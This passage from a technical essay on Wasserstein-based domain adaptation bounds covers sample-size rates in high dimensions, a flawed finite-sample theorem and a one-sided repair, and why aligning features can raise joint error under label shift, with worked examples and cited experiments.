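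½ · d/(d + 1) · n^(−1/d).

Every transport plan moves each target point's mass at least as far as the nearest source point, so the average of Ŵ is at least this large too.

| Dimension | n^(−1/d) at n = 10,000 | Average Ŵ for identical domains, at least | Data needed to halve n^(−1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 8 times as much |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 1,024 times |
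| 100 | 0.91 | 0.45 | about 10^30 times |

If a hypothesis outputs both 0 and 1 on a space of diameter 1, its Lipschitz constant K is at least 1. The estimated distance term 2K·Ŵ for two identical domains then averages at least 0.90 in 100 dimensions, the smaller of the two sizes used for WDGRL's feature vectors, although the true distance is 0.

The same rate holds beyond uniform distributions. For distributions with light enough tails, Fournier and Guillin prove that the average W1 between a distribution and its sample is at most a constant times n^(−1/2) in one dimension, n^(−1/2)·log(1 + n) in two, and n^(−1/d) in three or more. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit Dudley in the 1960s with a lower bound of the same order for every distribution that has a density. Their own version applies to any n points with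 any weights, so choosing the points carefully would not improve the rate.

The constants in the upper limits are large. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, calculated them for use in applications. For any distribution on a ten-dimensional ball of diameter 1, the average error with n sample points is at most 5.73·n^(−1/10). At n = 10,000 this limit is 2.28, more than twice the largest possible distance, and it falls below 1 only at about 38 million points. Fournier estimates that constants of this kind could be up to 15 times too large.

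### When the data have fewer dimensions than coordinates

Weed and Bach argue that many distributions met in practice are close to low-dimensional, and that the rate then depends on this intrinsic dimension. The dimension is measured by how many balls of diameter ε are needed to cover nearly all of the mass. If that number grows like ε^(−s) as ε shrinks, the rate is about n^(−1/s), regardless of the number of coordinates. For feature vectors with 100 coordinates that lie on a five-dimensional surface, the factor at n = 10,000 would be 0.16, instead of the 0.91 given by using all 100 dimensions.

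The data need only be near such a surface. If every point lies within ε of it, the fast rate lasts until n reaches roughly (3ε)^(−s), which is about 41 million for ε = 0.01 and s = 5. Beyond that, the sample is dense enough for the remaining dimensions to matter, and convergence slows. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) finds the same faster convergence at small n and extends the analysis to unbounded spaces.

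Tight clusters are even better. Suppose both domains put half of their mass in each of two balls of radius 0.01, in a space of diameter 1. We can match most points within their own ball, at a distance of at most 0.02, and move mass between the balls only to make up the difference in the two samples' shares. With 10,000 points per sample, Ŵ then averages at most 0.026, even in 100 dimensions. Features trained to separate two classes could plausibly look like this.

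But a learner doesn't know the intrinsic dimension, and any guarantee based on an estimate of it would have to account for the estimate's error.

### The missing dimension in an early bound

The finite-sample theorem of Redko and colleagues has no dimension in its error term. It replaces W1 with Ŵ and adds

√(2·log(1/δ)/ς′) · (1/√n_S + 1/√n_T),

where n_S and n_T are the sample sizes, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and ς′ is a constant below √2. For 10,000 points per domain and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.041.

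The proof uses the triangle inequality to go from populations to samples. Half of the term, 0.021, is supposed to bound the distance between the source distribution and its sample, and the other half does the same for the target. But for the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional ball, each of these distances is at least 0.18 for every possible sample of 10,000 points.

The problem comes from a condition in the concentration theorem that they use. Bolley, Guillin and Villani, in *Quantitative concentration inequalities for empirical measures on non-compact spaces*, prove that for a distribution μ with light tails and its sample μ̂ of N points,

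P(W1(μ, μ̂) > ε) ≤ exp(−c·N·ε²), provided that N ≥ N0·max(ε^(−(d′+2)), 1).

Here d′ is any number above d, c depends on how spread out the distribution is, and N0 depends on d′ and on the tails. Solving the condition for ε shows that the theorem applies only to deviations above about (N0/N)^(1/(d′+2)). If N0 were 1, this threshold would be about 0.46 for 10,000 points in ten dimensions. The theorem shows that deviations above the threshold are extremely unlikely, but it doesn't bound the probability of smaller ones.

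Covering a deviation of 0.021 would take about 10^20·N0 points. Even that many would not fix the proof, because for a fixed δ, the deviation it must cover shrinks like N^(−1/2) as the sample grows. The condition then requires N to exceed a multiple of N^((d′+2)/2), which grows faster than N, so more data eventually makes the condition harder to meet.

This is difficult to see in the preprint by Redko and colleagues, which states the condition correctly when quoting the concentration theorem but replaces ε with δ in the adaptation theorem. Taken literally, the condition in the adaptation theorem requires 20^12·N0 points, or about 4 × 10^15·N0, when δ = 0.05 and d′ is close to 10. Even that is not enough for the proof. With N0 = 1, the proof would imply that each population is within about 3 × 10^(−8) of its sample, but the uniform distribution on the ball is at least 0.012 away from its sample.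 Their multi-source theorem includes the same error term for every source.

Bolley and colleagues point out that one can drop the condition on N by multiplying the probability bound by a larger constant, C(ε). In our example on the ten-dimensional ball, W1(μ, μ̂) exceeds 0.1 with certainty until N is about 3.7 million, so with c = 0.7 the constant C(0.1) has to be more than e^26,000. They leave open whether the exponent d + 2 is the best possible.

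Fournier and Guillin later improved the result. For bounded data in more than two dimensions, they bound the probability of a deviation larger than ε by C·exp(−c·N·ε^d) for ε up to 1, where C and c are constants they do not calculate. For a fixed δ, the bound on the deviation is then proportional to N^(−1/d), consistent with the rates above. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* uses this version in its adaptation bound, which therefore includes a term of order n^(−1/d) for each sample.

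### A one-sided bound without the dimension

Only an underestimate of W1 can invalidate the bound, and the estimate Ŵ does not underestimate it on average, so neither paper needed to control the error in both directions.

To see why, fix any function f with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The gap between its averages on the two samples is, on average over samples, equal to its gap on the two populations. Ŵ is the largest sample gap over all such functions, so it is at least the sample gap of f. Averaging over samples gives

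E[Ŵ] ≥ E_T[f] − E_S[f].

This holds for every f, including the one whose gap on the populations is W1. Hence E[Ŵ] ≥ W1.

It remains to limit how far Ŵ can fall below its own average. Let D be the diameter of the space. Replacing one source point changes the position of 1/n_S of the mass, so it changes Ŵ by at most D/n_S. For a target point the limit is D/n_T. McDiarmid's inequality says that a function of independent draws stays close to its average if no single draw can change it much. Here it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

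W1 ≤ Ŵ + D·√((1/n_S + 1/n_T)·log(1/δ)/2).

For D = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 points per domain, the added slack is 0.017 in any dimension. Weed and Bach use the same argument for the distance between one sample and its population, and also get a deviation that doesn't depend on dimension.

This also repairs the theorem of Redko and colleagues. When D is at most about 1.68, their error term is larger than the slack, so their inequality holds at every sample size, with no condition involving N0. In their setting, D is the diameter in the kernel distance, which is at most √2 if the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* could also use the slack, since for W1 its method needs only an upper bound on the distance between the domains.

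The bound still depends on the dimension through Ŵ. For identical domains on the 100-dimensional ball, Ŵ averages at least 0.45, and the bound is no tighter than that. The advantage is that we don't need to know the intrinsic dimension to use the bound. If the features lie on a five-dimensional surface or in tight clusters, Ŵ will be small and the bound will be tighter.

We can't reliably remove the excess by splitting the target sample in half and subtracting Ŵ between the halves from Ŵ between source and target, because the excess depends on both distributions. Suppose that all of the source is at the centre of the 100-dimensional ball and the target is uniform on the ball. Only one transport plan is possible, so Ŵ has no excess and averages the true distance of 0.495. The two halves of the target sample are at least 0.45 apart on average, so subtracting that distance would leave less than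 0.05.

McDiarmid's inequality also requires independent draws. In the hospital benchmark, each training hospital's patches come from only ten slides. If the slides are the independent units and contribute equally, replacing one slide moves a tenth of the mass. The slack for that hospital is then at least 0.39·D, however many patches each slide provides.

With several sources, we can bound k separate distances at once by replacing log(1/δ) with log(k/δ). For a mixture with weights fixed in advance, each point from source j has α_j/n_j of the mass, so we replace 1/n_S with Σ α_j²/n_j. With three equally weighted sources of 10,000 points each, the slack for the mixture is 0.014.

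### Features learned from the same data

The proof that E[Ŵ] ≥ W1 fixes a function on the feature space before the samples are drawn, so it assumes that the feature extractor is also fixed beforehand. In adversarial training, the extractor depends on the samples because it is trained to make the distance measured on them small.

Selecting a feature can be enough to make the bound fail. Suppose the extractor picks the feature with the smallest Ŵ from 1,000 independent yes/no features. Each feature equals 1 for half of the source and three-quarters of the target, so its true distance is 0.25. With 100 points per domain, Ŵ for any one feature has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the smallest of the 1,000 values is typically around 0.04. The slack for samples of this size is 0.17, so the bound for the selected feature would be about 0.21, below the true distance.

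A neural network is far more flexible than this. In the method of Shen and colleagues, the extractor and the critic train on the same source and target sets used to estimate the distance. A flexible enough extractor could map every target training point onto a source training point while keeping new target points far away, so Ŵ would be 0 on the training data and large on new data.

A held-out sample solves the problem. After training, we pass fresh source and target points through the frozen extractor and compute Ŵ between their feature vectors. The extractor does not depend on these points, so the one-sided bound applies again. The fresh target points need no labels, so they are relatively easy to collect. Estimating the source error also requires fresh labelled points, because the classifier was fitted to the old ones. The features must have a known diameter D. If we rescale every feature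 vector to length 1, D is at most 2, and the slack for 10,000 points per domain is 0.035.

Comparing several trained networks on the same held-out points reintroduces a small selection effect. For 100 networks, log(1/δ) becomes log(100/δ), which raises the slack from 0.035 to 0.055.

Holding out some data is much simpler than training on all of it and requiring a bound that holds for every possible extractor at once. If there are M extractors, such a bound has log(M/δ) in its slack. In the example with 1,000 features, this raises the slack from 0.17 to 0.31, which is enough to cover the true distance. But an extractor with p parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2^(32p) versions, so log M is about 22p. With D = 1 and equal samples, a slack of 0.1 then requires about 2,200 points per domain for every parameter, or 2.2 billion for a network with a million parameters. More refined counts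 could lower this number, and mutual-information bounds instead measure how much the trained network depends on its sample. A standard uniform bound would control the sampling error for every function with slope at most 1, which puts n^(−1/d) back into the slack.

### Entropic and sliced distances

The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm solves entropic transport, a smoothed problem that adds a penalty to the transport cost. The penalty is η times the KL divergence between the plan and random pairing, and it spreads each point's mass over several destinations. The result is still a transport plan, so the average distance it moves mass is at least Ŵ and the one-sided bound stays valid. With n points in each sample, the best plan without the penalty pairs them one to one, and its divergence from random pairing is log n. The smoothed plan's average distance is therefore at most Ŵ + η·log n. For η = 0.01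 and n = 10,000, smoothing adds at most 0.092.

The effect of smoothing on the sampling error is less clear. Weed and Bach suggested in 2017 that entropic distances might converge faster than W1 in high dimensions. At very high η, the plan approaches random pairing, and its cost approaches the average distance between a source point and a target point. That average is easy to estimate from a sample, but for identical domains on the 100-dimensional ball it is about 0.70, which is larger than the excess that smoothing was meant to reduce.

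A common correction subtracts half of each domain's smoothed distance to itself, so that the distance between identical domains is 0. Like subtracting the excess, this loses the guarantee. In the example with the source at the centre of the ball, the corrected distance at high η is about 0.15, while W1 is 0.495. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives a finite-sample rate for the map that entropic transport produces, but it assumes that both distributions have bounded densities on a common region and that one density stays above a positive constant there. Features on a low-dimensional surface do not satisfy these assumptions.

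The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both distributions onto a line, computes W1 there, and averages the result over all directions. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid the slow convergence of W1, since every calculation is one-dimensional. According to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, the sampling error for bounded data falls like n^(−1/2) in any dimension. In practice, one averages over a finite number of random directions, which adds a second error. With 10,000 points per domain, about 2,500 directions keep this second error no larger than the sampling error.

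However, the sliced distance cannot simply replace W1 in the bound. Projection shortens distances, so the sliced distance is never more than W1 and can be much less. If the target is a copy of the source shifted by a distance of 1 in 100-dimensional space, W1 is 1 and the sliced distance is about 0.08. Multiplying the sliced distance by a constant would not fix this in general. Between the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional ball and a sample of n points from it, W1 falls no faster than n^(−1/10) while the sliced distance falls like n^(−1/2), so the ratio of W1 to the sliced distance grows without limit. The sliced distance is better suited to testing whether two samples come from the same distribution, as in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025).

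A different kind of projection gives a valid bound for simple classifiers. Suppose the feature extractor is followed by a single linear layer and a fixed scalar function, so that h depends on the feature vector only through one direction. Then |h − h′| depends on two directions, which span a plane, and its averages on the two domains differ by at most 2K times the W1 distance between their projections onto that plane. Maximizing this distance over all planes gives a bound that covers every pair of hypotheses. The one-sided argument still works because the maximized distance is also a maximum over functions with limited slope.

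For a plane fixed in advance, the excess in the empirical distance shrinks at the two-dimensional rate, close to n^(−1/2). Searching over all planes increases this excess. *Convergence rate of empirical measures in the subspace robust Wasserstein distance* (2025) studies convergence for a closely related distance. The search must also come close to the plane where the distance is largest; otherwise it understates the distance, as an undertrained critic does.

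## Why can a model fail on the target when the distance is zero?

Suppose a held-out sample suggests that source and target feature vectors have the same distribution, and the classifier makes no errors on the source. The three-term bound then reduces to λ, the joint error of the best single classifier on those features. Measuring λ requires target labels, so people often assume it is small. *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift* (2025), for instance, restates the bound of Shen and colleagues and says that a smaller Wasserstein distance means better generalisation to the target. That is true only if λ stays the same while the distance falls.

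*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example on the number line in which λ rises instead. The source is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 0 in the left half and label 1 in the right half. The target is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the left half and label 0 in the right half. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is perfect on both domains, so the joint error on the raw inputs is 0.

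Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so W1 is 0, and so is every other distance between distributions. But label 1 is now in the right half for the source and in the left half for the target. Whatever a classifier outputs at a point z, its losses there in the two domains are h(z) and 1 − h(z), in one order or the other. So for every classifier,

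ε_S + ε_T = 1.

After alignment, a classifier that fits the source perfectly misclassifies the whole target. The bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but it is vacuous. It was also vacuous on the raw inputs, where all the mass has to travel a distance of 2 and the distance term is 20 with K = 5. Alignment reduced that term to 0 but left no classifier that is accurate on both domains.

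An extractor that instead maps each target input x to 2 − x would have worked. The mapped target is again uniform between 0 and 1, but label 1 is in the right half, as in the source. Both extractors give a distance of 0 and allow a source error of 0, so telling them apart requires target labels.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces λ with D, the gap between the two labelling functions in the total-variation bound described earlier. D does not depend on the hypothesis class, but like λ, it requires target labels and rises to 1 in the aligned example. Zhao and colleagues say that for the raw inputs, D is 1/2 and λ is 1 if each hypothesis outputs 0 on a single interval and 1 elsewhere. In fact λ is also 1/2, because a hypothesis that outputs 0 only between −1 and −1/2 fits the source exactly and is wrong on half the target.

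### Why λ depends on the features

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) explains the rise in λ in general terms. Fixing the extractor leaves only the hypotheses that use its features, a subset of all combinations of extractor and classifier. Because λ is the smallest joint error over the available hypotheses, this restriction can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The discrepancy between the domains is a maximum over pairs of hypotheses, so it can only fall or stay the same. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) also attributes the trade-off to λ being a minimum and the discrepancy a maximum.

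A model can fail on the target at zero distance even when both domains share the same labelling rule. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two input coordinates, which we can call stain and cell shape, each between −1 and 1. A patch contains tumour exactly when its shape value is positive. In the source, all tumour patches are pale and all normal patches are dark. In the target, tumour patches are dark and normal patches are pale. If the extractor keeps only one coordinate, the distance is zero whichever one it keeps, because each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains. Either coordinate also predicts the source labels perfectly. A classifier that uses shape labels every target patch correctly, but one that uses stain gets them all wrong.

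In this example, covariate shift holds for the full inputs because P(y|x) is the same in both domains. It fails for the stain feature because a pale patch is tumour in the source domain and normal in the target domain. In general, covariate shift carries over to the features only if the extractor is invertible, so that it never merges inputs with different labels.

### When the class proportions differ

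Under label shift, λ must rise as the features are aligned, however the extractor pairs source points with target points. Let p_S and p_T be the shares of label 1 in the two domains. The average output of a hypothesis on the source differs from p_S by at most ε_S, and its average output on the target differs from p_T by at most ε_T. By duality, the two average outputs differ by at most K·W1. It follows that |p_S − p_T| ≤ ε_S + K·W1 + ε_T, or

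ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_S − p_T| − K·W1.

If half the source patches and 90% of the target patches contain tumour, then under perfect alignment the source and target errors add up to at least 0.4. A classifier with no source error predicts tumour for only half of the target patches, so its target error is at least 0.4.

The inequality also holds for the best joint hypothesis, so λ is at least |p_S − p_T| − K·W1. The last two terms of the upper bound, 2K·W1 + λ, therefore sum to at least |p_S − p_T| for any features. Under the general conversion given earlier, the bound must be below 0.25 to certify a misclassification rate below 50%, so it cannot do this when the class shares differ by 0.25 or more.

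Minimising the whole bound can select the wrong features even when λ is known. Suppose K = 1 and an extractor puts every normal patch at 0 and every tumour patch at 1. The classifier h(z) = z is then perfect in both domains, but W1 is 0.4 because the domains have different proportions of tumour patches. A second extractor aligns the domains by moving tumour patches that make up 40% of all target patches to 0.

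| Features | 2K·W1 | λ | Bound for h(z) = z | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes separated | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Domains aligned | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With several sources, the limit applies to each one:

ε_T ≥ |p_j − p_T| − K·W1(μ_j, μ_T) − ε_j.

If training aligned every source with the target and the model fitted every source perfectly, its target error would be at least the largest difference between a source's class share and the target's. Often the model cannot fit every source, because the same argument applies to pairs of sources. If two hospitals have tumour shares of 0.2 and 0.8 but identical feature distributions, the model's errors on them must add up to at least 0.6. Unlike a conflict with the unlabelled target, this one can be detected during training, because both hospitals' data are labelled.

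The mixture form is less restrictive because its limit depends only on the pooled share, Σ α_j·p_j. Equal weights on those two hospitals give a pooled share of 0.5, which removes the limit for a target whose share is also 0.5, but no weights can match a target share of 0.9. The learner also does not know the target share, though some methods estimate it under further assumptions.

Zhao and colleagues proved a limit of this kind using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let d_JS be the square root of that divergence, with logarithms to base 2 so that it is at most 1. A classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions in the two domains cannot be further apart than the features. Within each domain, the distribution of predictions is within √ε of the distribution of true labels. By the triangle inequality,

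d_JS(labels) ≤ d_JS(features) + √ε_S + √ε_T.

Since √ε_S + √ε_T is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)), this gives

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½·(d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

whenever the labels are further apart than the features. For shares of 0.5 and 0.9 and aligned features, the right-hand side is only about 0.07. This version covers classifiers that jump from 0 to 1, but so does the earlier argument if we replace K·W1 with the total variation between the features, and that still gives 0.4. Neither proof depends on how the features arise, so using separate extractors for source and target does not help. Both limits are 0 for the reversed intervals, where label 1 has a share of 1/2 in each domain, although the errors there add up to 1.

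*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that align features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. *On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance* (2021) likewise finds that Wasserstein alignment harms the target classifier when label shift is large. But a difference of 0.02 in class shares forces only 0.02 of error, which alignment could easily offset by correcting a difference in staining.

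### Experiments with label shift

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairings of the digit datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose digit frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. They then made the digit proportions differ more between datasets. One test removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the target. Another kept only zeros and ones in both datasets and removed 70% of MNIST's zeros. If the digits were equally common beforehand, either change creates a difference of about 0.27 in class shares. The decline was larger in these tests, which is consistent with the limit. Overfitting or a mismatch like the reversed intervals could also cause a decline, and they did not repeat the tests with equal proportions.

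*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on synthetic data with one normal distribution per class in each domain. The two classes were equally common in the source but made up 10% and 90% of the target. With perfect alignment and no source errors, target accuracy could be at most 60%. DANN reached 59.1%, whereas a network without adaptation reached 89.4%. A version with a Wasserstein critic averaged 50.8%, with a spread of 32 points. When the classes were equally common in the target too, every adaptation method exceeded 99%.

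### What no learner can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a better learning algorithm could avoid such failures. It considers three assumptions: the input distributions are close, some hypothesis has a low joint error, and covariate shift holds. The three-term bound shows that the first two are enough together, and the paper proves that covariate shift cannot replace either one.

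Covariate shift cannot replace a low joint error, even when the distance is small. For example, suppose 50 source points lie at 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99, all with label 0, and 50 target points lie at 0, 0.02, ..., 0.98. W1 is 0.01. No point occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds for any target labels. Now suppose the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. The learner's data are the same in both cases, and any hypothesis has target errors that add up to 1 across the two cases. So in at least one case, the learner's target error is 1/2 or more with probability at least 1/2. More points, placed closer together, make the distance as small as we like.

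Limiting the slope of h and h* excludes this construction. A labelling function that is 0 at 0.01 and 1 at 0.02 has a slope of 100, and with K = 100 the distance term is 2. But this limit does not make the true labels smooth. If they alternate like this and K is small, λ is large.

The other theorem shows that covariate shift and a low joint error are not enough when the domains are far apart. Let the source be spread over the interval from 0 to 1 and the hypotheses be thresholds that output 1 below a cut-off. The source labels are 1 except on a stretch of width 2s that ends at 1 − s. The target points all lie in the last stretch, of width s, between the source points there. If the target labels are all 1, the hypothesis that always outputs 1 has a joint error of 2s. If the target labels are all 0, a cut-off at 1 − 3s has a joint error of s. A good joint hypothesis exists either way, but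 the learner has no way to distinguish the two cases.

Reweighting, a common remedy that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target, is also unreliable in this setting. With enough data, it lowers the target error from 1 to 0 if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are 0.

Ben-David and colleagues argue that slight overlap between the domains would not change these results. Even if every point had a very small probability in the source, a finite sample would still miss most of the points that matter. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the input space grows. It also describes settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, so such data can provably help.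 These worst-case results rule out a guarantee from the stated assumptions, but adaptation may still work on a particular pair of hospitals.

### Covering the target instead of matching it

Johansson and colleagues argue that matching the distributions is often unnecessary. If covariate shift holds and the source has examples wherever the target does, a learner with enough data can succeed even when the proportions differ. Their bound has three terms. The first is the source loss, reweighted towards the target wherever source examples are dense enough. The second is the largest possible loss multiplied by a measure of how much target mass lies where source examples are scarce. The third is how much more label information the extractor loses on the target than on the source. Only the third term cannot be estimated without target labels. In the stain example the first two terms can be 0, so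 the third must be 1.

One experiment tested DANN with MNIST as the source and removed more and more digit classes from the target. When the target was also MNIST, DANN's target error rose steadily as classes were removed, even though the source still covered every target image. When the target was MNIST-M, DANN helped under small label shift but eventually did no better than a network without adaptation. A new classifier was then trained on DANN's frozen features using target labels, and it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The features had therefore kept most of the information about the target labels. This does not show that λ was small, because λ is small only if a single classifier works well on both domains. In the reversed-intervals example, a classifier trained on target labels would also be perfect on the target, although λ is 1.

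Wu and colleagues turn coverage into a training objective. Their relaxed Wasserstein distance, W_β, is the least average distance that target mass must move so that no region holds more than 1 + β times its source mass. In the example with normal patches at 0 and tumour patches at 1, β = 0.8 allows up to 90% of the target to be at 1, so W_β is 0 although W1 is 0.4. In the dual form of W_β, a critic maximises E_T[f] − (1 + β)·E_S[f] over non-negative functions with slope at most 1.

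A version of the three-term bound follows from this definition. The function |h − h*| is non-negative and has slope at most 2K, so

E_T|h − h*| ≤ (1 + β)·E_S|h − h*| + 2K·W_β.

The two triangle inequalities from the original proof then give

ε_T(h) ≤ (1 + β)·ε_S(h) + 2K·W_β + λ_β,

where λ_β is the smallest value of ε_T + (1 + β)·ε_S. For the separated classes this bound is 0, which is the true target error, whereas the ordinary bound was 0.8. The price is a larger multiple of the source error. The right β also depends on the target's class shares, which the learner does not know.

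On the synthetic data, all five relaxed methods reached at least 99.5% accuracy with β = 4. Two of them also exceeded 97% with β = 0.5, although full relaxed alignment and a perfect source fit would have limited them to 85%. Those two runs must have fallen short of full relaxed alignment.

Wu and colleagues also tested digits, with all ten classes in the source and either five or ten in the target. The limit from class shares also applies to several classes if we consider only whether a label belongs to a chosen group. With only five digits in the target, a model that aligns the domains perfectly and fits the source perfectly can reach at most 50% target accuracy. The last column shows results for a relaxed domain classifier that reweights the source, with β = 4.

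| Source and target | Target digits | No adaptation | DANN | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| MNIST to USPS | all | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| USPS to MNIST | all | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |

DANN did worse than no adaptation in three of the four tests with missing digits. The relaxed method beat no adaptation in every test, but by only 1.3 points in one, and it did worse than DANN on USPS to MNIST with all digits present.

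### Limiting the feature extractor

Relaxed alignment does not rule out reversed labels, since the aligned intervals have W_β = 0 for every β even though their labels are opposite. Wu and colleagues therefore add conditions on the extractor and the data. Suppose the extractor has Lipschitz constant L and maps source examples of different classes to features at least Δ apart. Suppose also that each target input is connected to an input in the region covered by the source, through a chain of target inputs with the same label and steps shorter than Δ/L. Each step then moves the features by less than Δ. If relaxed alignment keeps the whole chain close to source features, the chain cannot cross the gap between the classes, so the target input where it starts gets the right label.

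Their theorem allows exceptions. Let δ1 be the share of the target that is not aligned, δ2 the share of the source that is not separated, and δ3 the share of the target without a suitable chain. Then

ε_T ≤ (1 + β)·ε_S + 3δ1 + 2(1 + β)·δ2 + δ3.

With β = 0.8, a source error of 0.02, δ1 = δ2 = 0.01 and δ3 = 0.05, the bound is about 0.15. Unlike λ, δ3 does not depend on which extractor training finds, provided the other constants are fixed in advance. But it depends on target labels, so a user has to argue for its value from knowledge of the domains. Wu and colleagues give the example of a source with small and medium cats and dogs and a target with medium and large ones, where the medium animals connect the two domains.

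A slope limit alone does not prevent this failure. The extractor that reverses the labels on the intervals and the one that preserves them can both be continuous with slope at most 1. The theorem does not cover either extractor because a chain must start from an overlap, and the intervals have none.

Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping the extractor nearly invertible, for example by training it so that another network can reconstruct the input from the features. An invertible extractor loses no information, but it cannot make separate domains overlap. In the interval example, a reconstruction penalty would not identify the right extractor, because both extractors merge each source point with one target point.

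### What several labelled sources reveal about λ

For any given features, the learner can measure the joint error across the sources by training one classifier on all their labelled data to minimize its weighted error. Apart from sampling error and imperfect training, this minimum is a lower bound on λ_α, the joint error in the mixture form, because λ_α also includes the target error, which cannot be negative.

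Disagreement between two sources also limits their separate joint errors with the target. Suppose that sources i and j and the target all have the same feature distribution. Any classifier's errors on source i and the target add up to at least the average of |r_i − r_T|, and the same holds for source j. By the triangle inequality,

λ_i + λ_j ≥ average of |r_i − r_j|.

If two hospitals give opposite labels to 30% of the aligned patches, at least one of them has a joint error of 0.15 or more with the target, but you can't tell which one from their labels. Shui, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregating From Multiple Target-Shifted Sources*, illustrate this with two sources whose inputs have the same distribution as the target's but whose decision boundaries differ. Most methods for choosing sources compare only the inputs, so they would rate the two equally. Shui and colleagues conclude that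 the general problem is unsolvable without target labels.

No upper limit on λ follows from the source labels. Three hospitals can agree perfectly while the target reverses every label.

More sources can still prevent some bad choices of features. In the stain example, suppose a second source hospital has dark tumour patches and pale normal ones. No single rule based on stain then fits both source hospitals, so a network that has to fit both must use cell shape. This helps only if the sources differ from each other in the same way that the target differs from them. Treating one source as the target and testing on it measures the error for that source, and the result carries over to the real target only under a similar assumption.

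### Estimating λ with a few target labels

Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2019), in *On the analysis of adaptability in multi-source domain adaptation*, propose an estimator of λ for several sources. It needs some labelled target examples. They rescale each labelling function to have a total of 1 and treat it as a distribution of mass over the inputs. The error between a hypothesis and a labelling function f is then W2², the least average squared distance that the mass must travel. Their joint error is

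λ_W = min over h of { Σ α_j·W2²(h, f_j) + W2²(h, f_T) }.

The best h is a Wasserstein barycentre of the labelling functions, and the minimum measures how far apart they are. Redko and colleagues assume that the labelling functions have densities and are independent draws from a common population. They show that the barycentre is unique and that its estimate converges to the true one as the samples grow. In one dimension, their error bound shrinks to 0 only if the number of sources grows too. In higher dimensions, they add a smoothing penalty and assume that the true and estimated barycentres are strictly log-concave, which excludes distributions with several peaks.

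In the first experiment, two sources and a target have normally distributed classes. Source samples have 600 points, and the target sample has 40 labelled points. The estimate was 0.008 when the target labels matched the sources' and 0.056 when all the target labels were flipped. In both cases, the Wasserstein distance between source and target inputs was 0.01 for one source and 0.2 for the other.

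The second experiment uses two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The first source has 300 points, and four more sources are copies rotated by up to 15 degrees in either direction. The target has 20 labelled points and is rotated by between 0 and 360 degrees. Near 180 degrees, the target's crescents again lie close to the sources' but have the opposite labels, so the distance between the inputs is small and a nearest-neighbour classifier does badly. The estimate followed the classifier's target error as the angle changed, while W1 and MMD did not.

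However, λ_W cannot replace λ in the bound of Shen and colleagues because it is on a different scale. For the reversed intervals after alignment, the label-1 regions are half a unit apart, so with one source λ_W is 2 × (1/4)² = 0.125, although the true joint error is 1. Dividing the features by 100 would make λ_W 10,000 times smaller. λ_W also ignores the overall level of each labelling function, because it rescales each one to a total of 1. If two domains had matching inputs, λ_W would be 0 even if every patch had a 90% chance of tumour in one and a 10% chance in the other.

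The estimator may still help rank adaptation problems by difficulty. But Redko and colleagues do not compare it with the simplest use of the same labels, testing the classifier on them. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 40 randomly chosen target examples not used in its training, its misclassification rate on the target is below about 7% with 95% confidence, whatever λ is.

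## Does comparing inputs and labels together give a better guarantee?

The three-term bound needs λ because its distance compares only inputs. We could instead compare whole examples, each made of an input x and its label r. Let the cost of turning one example into another be

c = |r − r′| + K·ρ(x, x′).

With K = 5, moving a patch by 0.1 counts as a distance of 0.5, and changing its label from normal to tumour counts as a distance of 1. J(S, T) is W1 under this distance, the smallest average distance over all plans that turn source examples into target examples.

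### A bound without λ

*Algorithm-Dependent Bounds for Representation Learning of Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, by Chen and Marchand, shows that for every hypothesis with Lipschitz constant at most K,

|ε_T(h) − ε_α(h)| ≤ J(S_α, T),

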